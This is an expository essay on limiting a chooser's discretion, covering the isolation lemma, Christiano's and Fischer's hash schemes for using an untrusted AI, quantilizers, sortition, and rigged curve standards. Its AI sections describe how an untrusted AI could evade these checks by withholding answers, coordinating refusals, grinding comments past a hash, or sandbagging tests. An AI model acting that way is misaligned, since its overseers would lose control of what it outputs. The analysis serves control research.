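Faber and Harris (2026) found the exact worst case in *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma*, and ChatGPT helped discover a key argument. Ties are most likely when each valid set has a single element, as when an organiser picks whichever of 12 volunteers has the lowest random weight. Even then, weights from 1 to 1,200 single out one volunteer 99.5% of the time, so the original bound overstates the risk of a tie by a factor of about two.

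Random weights also avoid the extremely small numbers that the tie-breaking perturbation described earlier needs. The lemma's proof still works if each solution has its own cost. For the 24,264 yes/no decisions in Eldridge and colleagues' market model, weights up to about 2.4 million would be enough for a 99% chance of a single best schedule, if the solver finds the exact optimum.

But the organiser still has to confirm that no lighter valid timetable exists. This poses the same difficulty as confirming that a valid timetable comes first in dictionary order, because both are claims about all the alternatives.

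### Random halving

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had published a method in 1986 that needs no such claim. The organiser writes each timetable as six bits, as before, and flips a coin for each bit to decide whether to include it. A seventh flip decides whether the included bits must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. Any given timetable meets this condition with probability 1/2, so each condition halves the number of valid timetables on average. One possible draw goes like this:

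| Condition added | Valid timetables left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Bits 1, 4 and 6 contain an even number of 1s | 12 |
| Bits 2, 3 and 5 contain an odd number of 1s | 6 |
| Bits 3 and 6 contain an even number of 1s | 2 |
| Bits 2 and 5 contain an odd number of 1s | 1 |

The only answer left is 110100, or "A4 B2 C1". The checker only has to count some 1s, and an answerer that would otherwise put C in slot 4 can only give this answer or refuse.

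This draw was lucky. Suppose there are |S| valid answers and k conditions, so that μ = |S|/2^k answers survive on average. Each answer survives with probability 1/2^k, and any two different answers survive independently of each other. The probability that a given answer survives alongside another is therefore at most |S|/2^(2k), so it survives alone with probability at least 1/2^k − |S|/2^(2k). Adding this up over all |S| answers, the probability that exactly one survives is at least μ − μ². If k is chosen so that μ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, this is at least 3/16, or about 19%.

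The organiser usually doesn't know |S|, so doesn't know the right k. Picking k at random works with probability of order 1/n for answers of n bits. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better if its conditions don't depend on the question. A fast method whose conditions do depend on the question can't succeed more than two thirds of the time unless every problem in NP has small circuits, which would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

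The organiser also can't tell how many valid timetables are left after adding the random constraints. The answerer submits one that passes the check, but there may have been two others that it chose not to submit.

### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

Christiano's faster variant, from *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, finds the right number of random conditions through a series of questions. As in his original procedure, a filter tells the user only whether each AI succeeded. The user first finds the length of the shortest proof by binary search, halving the range of possible lengths with each question, which takes about 40 questions for lengths up to a trillion bits. With about 40 more, the user finds the largest number of random conditions that some proof of that length can meet. The user then asks for a proof that meets them all, and the filter lets the whole proof through.

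At ten minutes per question, 80 questions take just over 13 hours, not the centuries that the original procedure would need.

As Christiano explained in the comments, the faster variant returns a random proof of the shortest length, rather than the first proof in dictionary order. The choice isn't perfectly random, because more than one proof may be left at the end. If the conditions affected each proof independently, exactly one would be left about 72% of the time. In most other cases there would be two, and the last AI would have one bit of discretion.

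A false "no" does more damage here than that. Suppose answers have 64 bits and 2^40 of them are valid, so the search would end at around 40 conditions if every AI did its best. The user first asks an AI for an answer that meets 32 conditions. If it refuses, the search continues below 32 and ends at 31, even if every later AI does its best. The last AI can then choose among about 512 answers, which gives it 9 bits of influence. The variant relies on the same rewards as the original to prevent refusals, and Christiano later accepted that those rewards don't work.

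### Fischer's hash

*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a method that can be safe even when many answers are left. Fischer assumes that people will be satisfied with any answer that scores well enough, and calls the set of these answers S. Some of them, the set D, are dangerous, and the AI might return one because it serves the AI's own aims.

1. People choose a number m and draw a random hash function, which assigns each possible answer a value from 0 to m − 1.
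2. They give the AI the hash function along with the task, and ask for a satisfactory answer whose hash is 0.
3. The checker tests both conditions and rejects everything else.

The hash function must come from a strongly universal family, which means that each answer is equally likely to get any value and that the values of any two answers are independent. Valiant and Vazirani's conditions have this property. The four conditions in the timetable example act as a hash with m = 16, since each answer meets or fails each condition, which gives 16 possible combinations, and only one of them is acceptable.

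Each dangerous answer survives with probability 1/m, so the probability that at least one survives is at most |D|/m. On average, μ = |S|/m satisfactory answers survive. Any two of them survive independently of each other, so the variance of the number of survivors is the sum of their individual variances, which is less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, then implies that the probability that none survives is below 1/μ, or m/|S|.

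Suppose there are 2^40 satisfactory answers (about a trillion), of which 2^10 are dangerous.

| m | Answers left on average | Discretion in bits | Chance that a dangerous answer survives | Chance that no answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^25 | 32,768 | 15 | at most 1 in 32,768 | below 1 in 32,768 |
| 2^35 | 32 | 5 | at most 1 in 34 million | below 1 in 32 |
| 2^40 | 1 | about 0 | at most 1 in a billion | about 37% |

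The 37% in the last row assumes that all the hash values are independent, because the bound m/|S| is useless there. At m = 2^25 the AI still has 15 bits of discretion, but very probably every answer it can choose is safe. To remove the AI's discretion entirely, the checker has to accept a substantial chance of getting no answer.

If exactly one answer is left, it is a random member of S. Fischer compares this with quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of taking the best one.

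### Guessing the two sizes

Nobody knows |S| or |D| for a task that is hard enough to need such an AI. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar or easier problems with known solutions. For |D|, people could ask for dangerous answers, throw them away, and see how far they have to lower m before any appear. But an AI that holds back in this test makes D look smaller than it is.

Underestimating |D| can be serious. If there are 2^30 dangerous answers instead of 2^10, about 32 survive at m = 2^25, and the AI can almost certainly return one. A satisfactory answer chosen at random would be dangerous only 1 time in 1,024. At m = 2^35 the same error leaves the risk at 1 in 32 or less, so setting m close to |S| is safer when |D| is uncertain.

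Fischer expects a wide margin between the two numbers because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise, but Gwern disputed this, as described earlier. Another commenter doubted that the margin would be wide for anything close to a "pivotal act" (an action that decisively changes the world's prospects), since most such acts involve technology that could take over the world. That commenter still thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks. Fischer also limits the method to goals that most satisfactory answers would achieve safely.

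Software backdoors are a better case for the method. When asked about code that exploits an obscure compiler fault, Fischer replied that the method suits this case because such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations. The same reasoning applies to rare faults in the checker, which Fischer allows to be any program, even a large language model. An AI might find answers that fool the checker, but if those are rare among the answers that pass, the hash will probably exclude them. If the task is so hard that they outnumber real solutions, the hash will usually exclude all the real solutions instead.

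### Withholding

When no answer arrives, the checker's natural response is to lower m and try again. An AI can exploit this by staying silent until a dangerous answer is available. With 2^10 dangerous answers, about four remain at m = 2^8, so an AI that stays silent until then can return one of them.

One commenter recommended starting with a huge m and slowly lowering it until a proof appears. Fischer called this quite dangerous if the AI is withholding answers. The commenter replied that people should stop using such an AI, but they can't easily recognise one. In the example above, an honest and capable AI would have an answer at least 97% of the time at m = 2^35, so a failure to answer would be suspicious, but only someone who knew |S| could tell.

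Fischer's remedy is to compare the results of several different AIs, which could then deceive people only by coordinating. Fischer concedes that sufficiently capable AIs might coordinate by all refusing problems with some recognisable feature.

A simpler precaution is to fix the lowest acceptable m before the first question. Suppose people start with m at 2^40, halve it after every failure, use a new hash each time, and give up after 2^25. The probability that a dangerous answer survives in any of the 16 rounds is then below 1 in 16,000, because the total risk is less than twice the risk in the last round. The AI can still gain by withholding answers until the round in which it has 15 bits of discretion, but it can't get past the limit unless people agree to lower it.

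People also have to limit how often they redraw the hash without changing m. Suppose the organiser uses so many conditions that at most one timetable usually survives, and keeps redrawing until an answer arrives. An answerer can get C into slot 4 by refusing every draw whose surviving timetable has C elsewhere, and the organiser will notice only a longer wait. This takes about four draws with a surviving timetable on average, and ten such draws are enough 94% of the time.

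### Strings and designs

The hash gives every string of bits the same chance, but one design can have many spellings, and a design with more spellings is more likely to be drawn. Suppose the timetable format allows "last" as another way to write slot 4. The 18 valid timetables that use slot 4 have two spellings each, and the other six have one. C is in slot 4 in 12 of the 42 strings, so a random draw puts C there 29% of the time instead of 25%. With a hundred spellings of slot 4, the figure would be 33%.

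In software the effect can be far larger. Suppose there are 2^40 safe designs, each of which can be written as only one string, and 2^10 dangerous designs, each with a text field that has 2^30 possible contents. The dangerous designs then account for about one design in a billion, but half of the satisfactory strings.

Every free bit doubles the number of ways to write the same program, so a random valid program of up to a megabyte would almost certainly be close to a megabyte long and mostly filler. Christiano's variant largely avoids this by looking for the shortest valid length first.

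Fischer took the idea of the hash from blockchains, where computers compete to find data whose hash falls in a narrow range. They do this by changing a meaningless number until the hash fits. An AI could do the same by changing the comments in a program. To get a particular design accepted at m = 2^25, it would need to try about 33 million comments, which takes a computer very little time. The limit |D|/m still holds, but |D| has to include all the variants that differ only in their comments.

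The remedy is to put each answer in normal form before hashing it. A trusted program could delete the comments, rename the variables in a fixed way and sort the parts whose order doesn't matter. The six-bit code already does this for timetables. For programs the remedy can only be partial, because no procedure can recognise every case in which two programs do the same thing. Fischer also describes how to give some answers a higher chance of surviving than others, but using this to give every design an equal chance would require knowing how many ways each can be written.

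One commenter suggested random style rules instead, such as using only three of a processor's registers (its small internal stores for data). People can read such rules, unlike a hash, but nobody can say what share of the dangerous programs would meet them, whereas a hash excludes the same share of any set on average.

Normal form also makes the AI's task harder, because the AI can no longer solve the problem first and adjust the comments afterwards. An AI that finds solutions one at a time may need 33 million different ones at m = 2^25. A commenter worried that extra constraints might therefore require a stronger AI, which people would rather not build. Fischer replies that a smaller m may be enough for an AI of limited ability, since a few dangerous answers would survive but the AI might be unable to find them. This assumes that, as m grows, the difficulty of finding safe answers doesn't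 rise faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones, which Fischer hasn't examined in detail. Fischer considers the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built a powerful, untrustworthy AI at all.

### Can fixed weights replace random ones?

Random draws are inconvenient because someone has to make them and others have to trust that they were fair. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to replace the isolation lemma's random weights with weights that a fixed procedure calculates. This is an example of derandomization, the removal of random numbers from an algorithm. Their main test case has been bipartite perfect matching.

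Suppose talk A can go in slot 1 or 2, B in 1 or 3, and C in 2 or 3. A perfect matching gives every talk a slot and every slot a talk. There are two, "A1 B3 C2" and "A2 B1 C3". A single computer can find one easily, even for large conferences, by methods known since the 1960s. Using many processors at once is harder. If one processor places A and another places B, the first may follow "A1 B3 C2" while the second follows "A2 B1 C3", which puts both talks in slot 1.

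Mulmuley and the Vaziranis invented the isolation lemma to solve this. With random weights, there is almost always a single lightest matching. Each processor takes one pair, lowers its weight by 1, and calculates whether the lowest total also falls by 1. It falls for exactly the pairs in the lightest matching, so the processors all find the same matching without communicating. This puts the problem in the randomised version of NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of log n.

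In 2016, Stephen Fenner, Rohit Gurjar and Thomas Thierauf found a method that uses no random numbers and takes about log n rounds. Each round gives the pairs new weights and keeps only the pairs that belong to some lightest matching. In the example, the two timetables together form a ring of six pairs that alternate between one timetable and the other. If A1 has weight 2 and every other pair has weight 1, "A2 B1 C3" is lighter and the ring breaks. Suitable weights break the short rings first and then longer ones, until a single matching is left. But the researchers had no fast way to calculate, without random numbers, which pairs to keep after each round, so they combined the weights from all the rounds into very large numbers and needed a quasi-polynomial number of processors. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) gives n^(log n) as an example of such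 growth, which is about 10^30 for n = 1,000.

*Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026) removed this obstacle. It replaces each allowed pair with a fixed rectangular block of numbers and adds some extra columns. A perfect matching exists exactly when no row of the resulting table is a combination of the others, which many processors can test quickly. For three talks, each block has 75 rows and 28 columns. An extended version calculates the best total weight of any matching, which the 2016 method lacked. The rounds then need only a polynomial number of processors, and the method finds a matching as well as showing that one exists.

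This changes nothing for an organiser with an ordinary computer. A commenter on Limaye and Husfeldt's post didn't expect the result to make parallel programs faster in practice either, but considered it a major theoretical result.

### Why fresh constraints differ from fixed ones

The matching result doesn't derandomize the isolation lemma in general. Chatterjee and colleagues choose weights to suit the network in every round, whereas the lemma's random weights work without being fitted to the network. The result also covers only bipartite networks, in which every link joins one side to the other. The paper also considers linear matroid intersection, a broader problem that includes connecting a network using links that all have different colours. For that problem, it shows how to tell whether a solution exists but not how to find one. *A Deterministic Separation Lemma* (2026) notes that nobody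 has found a fully deterministic version of the isolation lemma.

No short list of fixed weightings can work for every collection of valid sets. To work, a list of L weightings, with weights from 1 to N, would always have to include one that makes exactly one set the lightest. *Impossibility of Derandomizing the Isolation Lemma for all Families* (Agrawal, Gurjar and Thierauf, 2020) gives two proofs that no such short list exists, one of them from 1995.

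1. Start with all 2^n sets that n elements can form. Some weighting on the list has a unique lightest set.
2. Remove that set. The lowest total under that weighting rises by at least 1.
3. Repeat until one set is left, which takes 2^n − 1 removals.
4. No total can exceed nN, so the L weightings together allow at most L × n × N removals.

With 100 elements and weights up to a million, the list would need more than 10^22 weightings.

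This limit doesn't apply to the lemma because someone fixes the question before the organiser draws the weights, which then work for that question with high probability. If the organiser fixes the weights first, there is always some question for which they fail. An AI that knows the weights and helps to write the question could look for a question that leaves it a choice.

Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether short lists exist for all questions whose answers a computer can check quickly, the kind an organiser would ask. Dell and colleagues report that, under plausible assumptions, short lists of conditions like Valiant and Vazirani's are likely to exist for these questions. But such a list guarantees only that at least one entry leaves exactly one answer. The organiser wouldn't know which entry, and an AI could refuse under every entry except one that suits it.

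A pseudodeterministic algorithm can also supply the weights. Agarwala and Varma mention one by Goldwasser and Ofer Grossman for bipartite matching. Using such an algorithm makes the result reproducible, but it also lets an AI work out the weights in advance.

A fixed hash has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI's earlier answer included a program that does something harmful when it later reads a certain code word. If the hash never changes, the AI can choose a code word that will pass. But if people draw a new hash for every question, a code word chosen in advance passes with probability 1/m.

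Whoever draws the hash can also misuse it. Someone who tries a million hashes, using an AI to find which answers survive each one, has about 20 bits of influence over the result. People can prevent this by rolling dice in public after the question is final and converting the rolls into a hash by a rule they announced beforehand.

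## Does it help to pick at random among many offered answers?

The organiser can ask for many answers and pick one at random, instead of using a hash chosen by the checker to limit which answers the answerer may submit. Suppose the organiser asks for 1,000 valid timetables for several hundred talks, runs the checker on each, and draws a number from 1 to 1,000. The answerer can't influence the number, but it chooses which timetables are on the list. If a share f of them put C in the last slot, C ends up there with probability f, so if all of them do, C is certain to end up there.

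The list also gives the answerer more freedom than a single answer would. If 2^40 timetables are valid, one timetable can carry 40 bits, while a list of 1,000 can carry about 31,000 bits, even if a program sorts the list first. A program should therefore pick one answer at random and delete the rest before anyone reads the list.

### Demanding different answers

The organiser can require all the answers on the list to be different. In the conference with three talks, C is in slot 4 in six of the 24 valid timetables. A list of six different timetables could therefore have C in slot 4 in all of them, but a list of 12 could have it there in at most half, and a list of all 24 has it there in exactly a quarter. In general, if B valid answers are bad, a random pick from a list of L different valid answers is bad with probability at most B/L.

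Picking at random works well when bad answers are rare and people can get a long list. With 2^10 dangerous answers, as in the earlier Fischer's hash example, a list of 1,000 could consist entirely of dangerous ones, but at most about 0.1% of a list of a million could be dangerous. The answers have to be in normal form, or the answerer can repeat one design with different comments. Picking at random doesn't help with an ordinary outcome such as C's slot, because a large conference has far more timetables with C at the end than anyone could list, so every timetable offered could be one of them.

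A stricter rule requires the answers to differ a lot. *Algorithms for the Diverse-k-SAT problem* (2024) measures the difference between two solutions by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. If any two timetables on the list must place at least two of the three talks differently, the answerer can submit "A1 B2 C4", "A2 B3 C4" and "A3 B1 C4", and C is always last. If they must place all three talks differently, C can be in slot 4 only once, so a random pick from a list of four puts C there a quarter of the time. With 300 talks and 40 slots, requiring every talk to move would limit the list to 40 timetables. Requiring only 90% of the talks to move would again let C stay in the same slot. Diversity helps only if the measure covers whatever the answerer cares about, which the organiser may not know.

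### Drawing from every valid answer

If the list contained every valid answer, a random draw would produce each outcome at its base rate, and the answerer would have no influence. A list of 2^40 timetables is too long to write out, but one can still draw from it at random if one can count the timetables in each part of it.

Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani described the method in 1986. It chooses an answer one bit at a time, and the probability that a bit is 0 equals the share of the remaining valid answers that have 0 in that position. In the small conference, half the valid timetables start with 0, and half of those start with 00, so the first two bits are each 0 with probability 1/2. If both are 0, A is in slot 1 and six timetables remain. Two of them have B in slot 2 and four have B in slot 3 or 4, so the next bit is 0 with probability 1/3. Continuing like this gives every timetable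 a probability of exactly 1/24.

Exact counting is usually much harder than finding a solution. Jerrum and colleagues showed that approximate counts are enough for a nearly uniform draw, and that a computer can obtain them with a device that answers NP questions. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, achieved an exactly uniform draw with the same device. For answers of n bits, their method works roughly like this:

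1. If there are at most 2n² valid answers, list them all and draw one.
2. Otherwise, pick a random hash function that sorts the answers into cells, and confirm that every cell has fewer than 2n² valid answers. The method chooses the number of cells so that, with a probability of at least 90%, each also has at least n²/2.
3. Draw a cell and list all its valid answers.
4. Draw a number from 1 to 2n². If the list has an answer with that number, return it. If not, start again.

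The last step corrects for differences in cell size. Without it, an answer in a cell of 10 would be three times as likely to be picked as an answer in a cell of 30.

Soos, Gocht and Meel write in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving* that this method never scaled beyond a few tens of variables in practice, because its hash functions are too complicated for solvers. The program UniGen replaced them with random parity conditions like Valiant and Vazirani's. Solvers struggle with conditions that involve many variables, so *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) applies the parity conditions only to a subset of variables whose values determine the rest.

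The third version, UniGen3, produced samples for 1,063 of 1,896 test formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. It drew 500 solutions of a formula with 395,951 variables in 924 seconds, but ran out of time on one with 849 variables. In these tests, it guaranteed only that no solution was more than 17 times as likely as in a uniform draw. However, it passed a separate uniformity test on all 35 formulas that Soos and colleagues tried.

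In *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, Delannoy and Meel (2022) lowered this factor to 1.3. Their program, UniSamp, handled all 562 of its test formulas within an hour. One formula with 188,361 variables took 315 seconds per solution, but another with only 1,216 took 3,255. The 1986 method timed out on 544 of the same formulas, and Bellare and colleagues' method timed out on all of them. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) proves that, for certain random formulas with long clauses, the expected time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of variables. Timetables aren't random formulas, so this proof doesn't cover them.

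These factors also limit the risk of drawing a bad answer. If a share p of the valid answers is bad, a draw with a factor of 1.3 returns one of them with probability at most 1.3p. The unevenness comes from the program's own random choices, so it doesn't favour anyone's aims.

### If the answerer lists the cell

All these programs rely on a trusted solver to find every answer in a cell. Someone with such a solver often doesn't need an untrusted AI. But the last step of Bellare and colleagues' method is also useful when an untrusted AI supplies the list of answers.

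In the earlier example, 30% of valid plans use an insecure database. Suppose the operators pick a hash condition that about 32 valid plans meet, ask the AI for all of them, and draw a number from 1 to 64 to select one. If the AI is honest, they get a plan about half the time, and an insecure one about 15% of the time. An AI that wants an insecure plan can list only the ten or so insecure ones, but the chance of drawing one is still about 15%, because the draws that would have selected other plans now fail.

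If the operators keep trying until they get a plan, the AI gains, because that plan will always be insecure. If they stop after two attempts, the risk of an insecure plan is about 28%, compared with 30% for a random valid plan and 51% when the AI could choose between two random plans. But the operators will then often get no plan at all, even from an honest AI. They also have to choose the hash and the highest number without the AI's help.

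### Quantilizers

A random valid answer may be safe but mediocre. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between drawing at random and taking the best answer. It starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the plans competent organisers would make, ranks the plans by a score, and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

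To see how this limits harm, let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution. The quantilizer picks only plans in the top share q, in their original proportions, so it picks plan a with probability at most D(a)/q. If plan a does harm c(a), which is never negative, the expected harm is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q over all plans, or 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

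For example, suppose human organisers write 1,000 plans, ranked by ticket sales. Two of the plans would overcrowd the hall and lead to a $50,000 fine. In the worst case, these two also sell the most tickets.

| How the organiser picks a plan | Chance of overcrowding | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 at random | 0.2% | $100 |
| From the top 10% (q = 0.1) | 2% | $1,000 |
| From the top 1% (q = 0.01) | 20% | $10,000 |
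| The plan with the highest sales | 100% | $50,000 |

The limit is the same as for an answerer that chooses among k = 1/q random answers, and it compounds over a series of plans in the same way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Taylor proved that no other method gives a better guarantee when all people know about the harm is that it is low on average in the base distribution. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the score may greatly underrate some plans, either copying the base distribution or taking the top plan gives a better guarantee.

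Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. They did much better than systems that simply imitated human players in only one game, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two.

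The base distribution must come from a source other than the answerer. Ranking an untrusted list and drawing from the top is worse than drawing at random from the whole list. If an AI writes the 1,000 plans, it can make 100 of them overcrowd the hall and sell the most tickets. A random draw from the whole list then picks a dangerous plan 10% of the time, but a draw from the top tenth picks one every time. The bound still holds, since 100% is ten times 10%, but it no longer protects anyone.

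It isn't obvious where else to get a base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a model to imitate what people write. Such a model might imitate someone with bad intentions, or a deceptive AI that poses as a person, and this becomes more likely as q shrinks. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since the best of 1,000 samples provides only about 10 bits of optimisation.

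### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies already use a lottery to choose among valid answers. In an assembly, a panel of ordinary people recommends policy. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) counts more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries that run assemblies. The organisers invite a random sample of the population, and those who agree to take part form a pool. Since some groups volunteer more often than others, the panel has to meet quotas. For example, a panel of 100 might need exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a degree. Usually many possible panels meet the quotas, so someone or something has to choose one.

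Earlier software searched for any panel that met the quotas. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) criticised these methods because they didn't guarantee volunteers even a minimum chance of selection. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that makes the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) reports that this method was used for the German citizens' assembly on nutrition.

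The chances can't be exactly equal. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs five of each, a graduate has about a 6% chance of being picked and a non-graduate has a 25% chance. A graduate who claims not to have a degree raises their chance to 24%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) evaluates selection methods partly by how far they limit the gains from lying.

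More than one lottery can give everyone an equal chance, so someone also has to choose which lottery to use. Suppose a panel needs one of two women, Ana and Bea, and one of two men, Carl and Dan. Picking one of the four possible pairs at random gives everyone a 50% chance, but so does a coin flip between Ana with Carl and Bea with Dan. Whoever designs the second lottery decides that Ana and Dan can never serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that the lotteries from the 2021 method choose among only a few of the possible panels, and that details of the software determine which ones.

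Their alternative is to draw uniformly at random from all panels that meet the quotas. The quotas alone determine this lottery, which leaves "no room for discretion by the organizers or algorithm". Organisers can explain it as drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and repeating until a panel fits. Running the lottery that way would take far too long, so the program takes as many of the quotas as it can handle, counts the panels that meet them, draws from those panels, and rejects any that break the remaining quotas.

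This worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems, although deciding whether any valid panel exists is NP-complete in general. The other eight had unusually many quotas. When de Azevedo and Gölz left out one category of quotas, such as age, uniform draws were more likely than the earlier method to meet those quotas by chance. But uniform draws give volunteers less equal chances of being selected. A second version lets the organisers set these chances, then makes the lottery as random as those chances allow.

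Organisers could publish 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and draw three digits on stage so that the public could watch. Volunteers could calculate their chances by counting the panels that include them. The audience would see that the draw from the list was fair, but someone would still have to show that the list was a fair selection of the valid panels.

### Comparing a chosen answer with random ones

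People can also let someone choose freely and then compare the choice with random valid answers. Maria Chikina, Alan Frieze and Wesley Pegden developed a test of this kind for electoral maps. US states divide themselves into districts, and a legislature can choose among a vast number of valid maps, including ones that favour its own party.

Nobody knows how to guarantee a representative sample of these maps in reasonable time. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (2016) therefore starts from the map under suspicion:

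1. Make a small random change to the districts that keeps the map valid, then another, and so on for a very large number of steps.
2. Measure each map's partisan bias.
3. Calculate ε, the share of these maps that are at least as biased as the original.

If the original were a random valid map, the probability of an ε this small would be at most √(2ε). *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) states this as a significance level. For example, if one map in a million is as biased as the original, the level is about 0.0014. The calculation holds even if the walk covers only a small part of the possible maps, because few starting points for a walk of this kind can stand out from their own surroundings.

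An older test by Besag and Clifford gives a stronger result. It runs two walks from the original map and divides the steps between them at random. A random valid map would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined sequence, so the significance level is ε itself. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019) builds on both tests to report separately how unusual a map is and how strong the evidence for that is.

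Pennsylvania's congressional map was an extreme outlier in favour of Republicans under several measures of bias and several definitions of a valid map. The state's Supreme Court struck the map down in 2018, in a case where Pegden testified as an expert. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (2017) found that Wisconsin's map was also an outlier, with a significance level between 0.0002 and 0.0008 depending on the assumptions.

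An outlier is strong evidence that the map isn't a random choice among the maps that count as valid in the test. It doesn't prove a partisan motive, because the mapmakers may have followed a legitimate aim that wasn't included in the test, such as keeping a community together. Testers also have to choose the measure of bias in advance, because someone who tries 100 unrelated measures at the 1% level should expect about one false alarm.

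Passing the test proves much less, because an answerer that knows the measure can pick an answer just inside the limit. At a 1% significance level in Besag and Clifford's test, that answer can still serve the answerer better than almost 99% of the answers on the walk, which is about 6.6 bits of optimisation power. The answerer can also favour someone in a way that nobody measures.

The test helps the conference organiser more with a series of timetables than with a single one. One timetable with C in slot 4 isn't suspicious, but twelve in a row would be, so the organiser can detect a pattern without banning any individual timetable.

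The organiser can also run the test without being able to find a valid timetable. The answerer supplies the first one, and the organiser only has to move talks around and run the checker. If hardly any moves are valid, the test will miss most manipulation, but it won't raise more false alarms.

The organiser could even use the timetable at the end of the walk instead of the answerer's. If the walk were long enough to reach all valid timetables about equally often, almost none of the answerer's influence would remain. For most problems, though, nobody knows how long the walk would need to be.

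## How is a chooser's freedom removed in practice?

This problem is older than capable AI. Mathematicians, software developers and people who write encryption standards often have many acceptable answers and need everyone to use the same one. They fix a rule for choosing the answer and let others check that the answer follows it. Sometimes they discover that whoever wrote the rule still controls most of the choice.

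### Many curves pass every published test

Much internet encryption relies on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + b. A point on the curve is a pair of whole numbers, x and y, for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime. Adding any two points gives a third. Adding a point to itself k times is quick, but on a good curve nobody knows a practical way to work out k from the result, so k can serve as a secret key. Most users share a few standard curves, so somebody has to choose b for them.

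Published tests reject curves with known weaknesses. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, counted the points on a million curves for a prime with 224 binary digits. Only 32 met the strictest version of the main requirement, that both the curve and its twist (a companion curve that attackers can exploit if software skips a check) have a prime number of points. At that rate, around 2^209 of the roughly 2^224 possible values of b should pass, so a designer who may publish any of them has about 209 bits of discretion.

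This is dangerous if the designer knows of a weakness that nobody else knows about. If one in a million of the curves that pass the published tests has the weakness, the designer can generate passing curves until a weak one turns up. Bernstein and colleagues wrote their paper as a satirical guide for such a designer. They used a harmless substitute for the weakness, searching for curves whose coefficients contain BADA55 when written in hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits.

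Some standards offer no protection against this. The paper mentions a Chinese curve from 2010 and a French one from 2011 that came with no explanation of how they were chosen.

NIST, the American standards agency, published seeds with its elliptic curves, so anyone can confirm that a curve's coefficient b follows from a hash of its seed. A designer therefore can't start with a particular b and work backwards, but can still try one seed after another. Only about one value of b in four billion starts with BADA55EC, yet Bernstein and colleagues, using a similar rule and 41 graphics processors, took less than seven hours to find a seed that produces one.

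SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a 2013 page from a website that assesses elliptic curves, points out that the banking standard that specified this method, hashing a seed to get a curve's coefficients, called it proof that the curves were random. The method proves only that the coefficients came out of a hash function. The US National Security Agency (NSA) produced the NIST curves, and how their seeds were chosen remains unexplained.

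The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda doubts that the NSA abused this freedom. He cites Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who argue that the agency would have needed to know of a very large class of weak curves, which researchers elsewhere would probably have found in the 25 years since. He has still offered a bounty to anyone who finds the phrases that supposedly produced the seeds. Finding them wouldn't fully settle the matter, because someone could have tried many phrases.

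### Rules that look natural

A German group called Brainpool objected to the unexplained seeds and took its own from the digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such values nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, because a designer can't have tampered with π. But the designer can choose which constant to use and what to do with its digits. Bernstein and colleagues varied six parts of a Brainpool-like rule:

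| Part of the rule | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | almost 34 | 5.1 |
| Which digit to start from, and whether to round | about 3 | 1.6 |
| Hash function | 10 | 3.3 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 | 3.2 |
| Length of the hash input and order of its bytes | 12 | 3.6 |
| How to get two coefficients from one seed | 8 | 3.0 |

Together these give nearly a million rules, or about 20 bits. A designer can easily justify any option, for example by saying that an older hash function follows precedent or that a newer one offers "maximum security". Each rule had about a 1 in 136,000 chance of producing a coefficient containing BADA55, so several did. The paper presents one of these as a designer might present it to the public. The rule, which looks simpler than Brainpool's, starts from cos(1), uses a current standard hash function, and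 counts upwards until a curve passes the tests.

The researchers found that people who see one such rule think of only a few alternatives and can't believe that there are a million, though the true number may be much larger. Another cryptographer, Jean-Philippe Aumasson, wrote a program that generates close to two million plausible constants, which is 21 bits from the first row of the table alone.

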